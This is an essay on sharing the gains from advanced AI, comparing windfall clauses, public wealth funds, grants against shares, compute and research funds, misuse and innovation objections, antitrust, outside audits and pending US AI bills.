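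A promise to share a windfall is attractive mainly because it costs a company little while the windfall is unlikely. That also makes the promise fragile, since the company has more reason to escape it as the windfall becomes more likely. OpenAI, for example, once capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap to make itself more attractive to investors, and the non-profit received about 26 percent of the shares.

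Replacing the cap with shares made a moderate gain safer for the non-profit but gave up most of an extreme one, which is the case the Windfall Clause was for. Suppose the cap had allowed investors $2 trillion in total. If the company produced $1 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would get $260 billion from its shares, where the cap would have left it nothing. If the company produced $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $2.6 trillion from its shares, compared with $8 trillion under the cap.

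Other companies have promised less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Dennis and colleagues note that this status does not oblige the company to give away profits above any threshold. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but they would still choose where the money went.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall. They defend the clause because a campaigner needs to convince only a few companies, rather than a majority of voters, and because the money can go to other countries. Governments spend most of their tax revenue at home, and in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid.

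### A fund that owns shares

A public wealth fund buys assets on behalf of citizens and pays them some of the returns. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed one for the United States. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and give every citizen a stake. OpenAI admits in its proposal that most of the gains could otherwise go to a few companies, including itself. The main argument for such a fund, given in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, is that if machines replace labour, most income will go to whoever owns the machines, so more people need to own them.

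This would help Americans whose wages fell, but not a call-centre worker in Manila who lost their job to the same AI system. Francesco Fuso Nerini, of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, makes this point about windfall taxes and wealth funds in general. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international wealth fund, through which a group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across countries. The fund would grow in value just when AI was disrupting the most jobs.

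Citizens may also have less control over such a fund than the word "stake" implies. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the usual formula would have given each resident about $2,050, but the governor cut the payment to about $1,020 to fill a budget gap. Residents could vote him out, and he did not win another term, but they could not sell their part of the fund or sue as owners for the money he withheld.

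### A grant and a share of equal value

Suppose a rich country with a large AI industry wants to help a small one. It can offer a grant of $100 million a year, with no end date, or give it shares in AI companies that pay $100 million a year in dividends. If both incomes continue for ever, and money a year from now is worth 5 percent less than money today, each is worth

100 ÷ 0.05 = $2,000 million

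A few years later, the rich country wants the small country's vote on an international rule about AI exports. The small country thinks the rule would cost it $300 million.

| | Grant | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income this year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Value if the income continues | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Income if AI profits double | $100 million | $200 million |
| Income if AI profits halve | $100 million | $50 million |
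| Possible loss from voting no | $2 billion | None |

With the grant, the small country will probably vote yes, because giving in costs it $300 million and refusing could cost $2 billion. With the shares, it can vote no and still collect its dividends, because a company cannot normally stop paying one shareholder while it pays the rest. Comparing the two countries' incomes would reveal no difference between the arrangements before the vote.

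The giver can make a grant less of a threat by promising notice before ending it. If it must give ten years' notice, the small country risks only the payments due after that, which are worth about $1.2 billion today. That still exceeds $300 million, but the country would have ten years to find the money elsewhere.

Shares are not perfectly safe either. A state that holds assets abroad depends to some extent on the goodwill of the country where they are held. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves. A small holding also gives almost no influence over the company, especially where the founders keep shares with extra votes. The shares in this example protect the small country's vote on the export rule, but they do not give it a vote on whether the company releases a dangerous model.

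### Funds for computing and training

A shared pool of computing power could work like CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for equipment that none of them would buy alone. Dennis and colleagues also suggest subsidies for cloud computing, which developers can use without buying chips. Cloud access is quick to arrange and easy to adjust, which makes it easy for the donor to withdraw. Chips in a recipient's own building are harder for the donor to take away, but somebody has to power, repair and eventually replace them.

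One input may achieve little without the others, as with fertiliser on a farm without water or chips in a laboratory without engineers. Engineers can also leave. Only one in five of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022, so a fund would have to pay for jobs as well as courses. One advantage of skills over a subscription is that the donor cannot cancel them. In Mozambique, one-time vouchers for seed and fertiliser kept raising harvests after the subsidy ended, partly because farmers had learned what the package could do.

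The money proposed for sharing AI's benefits is small compared with investment in data centres. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a global AI fund. That is 0.4 percent of the $750 billion that the World Bank expected companies to invest in data centres that year. More than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration on spreading AI more widely, but its commitments were voluntary.

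The UN offers more on the fourth kind of sharing. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, but it cannot bind companies or governments, and the American delegation in New Delhi said that it rejected global governance of AI.

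In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a different forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai and presented partly as a way to help developing countries build their own capacity. Members' influence would depend heavily on its voting rules and budget. They would have a real say if they could outvote China, but might have little if they relied on Chinese money and models.

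### A research network like the crop-breeding centres

The wheat and rice centres used foreign money and released their results freely, and national programmes adapted them. An AI network set up the same way could train models for neglected languages, local diseases or small farms, publish the weights, and pay teams in each country to adapt the models.

One small precedent is BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. According to Seger and colleagues, more than a thousand volunteers from around the world built it in about a year, with coordination from the company Hugging Face and money from the French government. BLOOM shows that a public project can release a model nobody can take back, but the leading companies' models soon surpassed it.

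A network would struggle to keep up with leading companies' models on general ability. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for one leading training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. The network would get more for its money by adapting open-weight models, as long as companies kept releasing them. If they stopped, the network would need either a far larger budget or a legal right to the models.

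The board of an institution set up to share AI's benefits would matter as much as its budget. The donors behind the crop centres chose wheat and rice first, and growers of dryland crops had to wait. The countries meant to benefit from AI could ask for half the board seats, and for multi-year funding so that a donor could not end a project after one vote it disliked.

### Does wider access mean wider misuse?

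Sharing the most capable systems could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the victims might well live in countries with the weakest defences. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could be large enough to outweigh the benefits of some schemes. This is a strong objection to sharing every model, but a weak one to sharing money, electricity, training or a tuberculosis tool, because these wouldn't help an attacker much. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such low-risk forms of sharing now.

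For more dangerous systems, they suggest structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and monitors its use. The developer of any closed model could cut off a government as well as a criminal, so structured access recreates the dependence that sharing was supposed to reduce. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the world safer but also preserved the inequality between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

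Part of the answer is to separate a supplier's power to cut off users for safety reasons from its other interests. A contract could let the supplier cut off a user at once for specified dangers, such as work on weapons, but require it to justify the decision within days to a panel that includes other countries. The supplier would have to give long notice before cutting off a user for any other reason. This would let it stop an attack without letting it punish a country for how it votes. However, the process would be slower and more awkward than leaving the decision to the supplier, which might refuse to sign.

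Restrictions also have to work to be worth their drawbacks. In 2023 Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights about a week later.

Sharing might also affect the race between countries, in ways that depend on what is shared. A country that trusts it will receive part of the gains has less reason to take risks to catch up, but one that receives the technology itself may get close enough to the leader to think racing is worthwhile. Promising a rival money and guaranteed use of AI is therefore a safer way to calm it than providing the means to build a leading model, although the rival will find those promises hard to trust.

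### Would sharing slow innovation?

Chips are scarce, so a chip that goes to a shared pool in Nairobi is unavailable to a leading developer. If that developer would otherwise have found a malaria drug sooner, people in Nairobi might be worse off for having the chip. High levies on profit could also discourage investment.

The objection is sound in principle, but the amounts are far too small for it to count against any current proposal. A $3 billion fund could not noticeably delay an industry that invests 250 times as much in a year. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would keep at least half of every additional dollar of profit, and would owe nothing until it was among the most profitable in the world. A slower pace might also be welcome, since it would give people more time to develop safety measures.

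Cheaper AI does not give people electricity or a vote, so falling prices do not remove the need for sharing. Some people doubt that need because prices fall and products spread on their own. The price of using a given model has fallen and will keep falling, but in early 2025 a month of moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface still cost about $18, which was 9 percent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia.

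### Limits on power that payments cannot replace

A company could pay a generous dividend to everyone on earth and still decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. Limiting that power requires rules that the company must follow even when it would rather not.

Competition law is the oldest of these. Authorities can block a merger, or stop a dominant company from using one product to shut rivals out of another. But American law lets a company keep a monopoly that it won by having a better product, and cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive distribution deals for several products, including its Gemini app. Courts may therefore act too late to stop an AI company from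 turning a short lead into a permanent advantage, and blocking a merger is likely to do more good than breaking up a company afterwards.

Outside evaluation, in which people who do not work for a developer test its models and check its safety claims, is faster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide its limits. They asked for compulsory independent audits and government safety standards. The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

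*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
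| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main rule | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Most distinctive power | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | A full licensing system | The least prescriptive of the three |

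The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on entrenchment. It would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which could in effect ban fully automated research. That would slow a leading company that might otherwise use its best model to extend its lead. The act covers models that a company uses only internally, where such a lead would first appear. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, when the lead it was meant to limit might already exist.

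None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those 11 earlier bills had reached the House floor. Developers are also trying to shape the legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. That is one critic's reading, but a company that helps write the rules it must follow has an interest in how strict they are.

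A strong law also needs people to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that because there are roughly five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A private assessor may be lenient with a developer that chooses and pays it.

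The power to block a model could be abused. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that an American government may punish a supplier for setting conditions. A Commerce Secretary with a veto over releases could also favour friendly companies. Published reasons, a right of appeal to the courts and regular reports to Congress would make such abuse harder without removing the veto.

Even a well-run American regulator would answer only to Americans. A hospital in Kenya might be safer because officials in Washington had tested its AI system, but Kenyans could not vote those officials out or appeal if they ordered the developer to withdraw the model. Until an international body has real authority, a country like Kenya can protect itself mainly through contracts. It could insist on a long notice period, keep its records in a form that another supplier's system can read, and ask the developer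 to leave a copy of the model with a neutral third party, who would release it if the service stopped. Several countries buying together would have a better chance of getting such terms.
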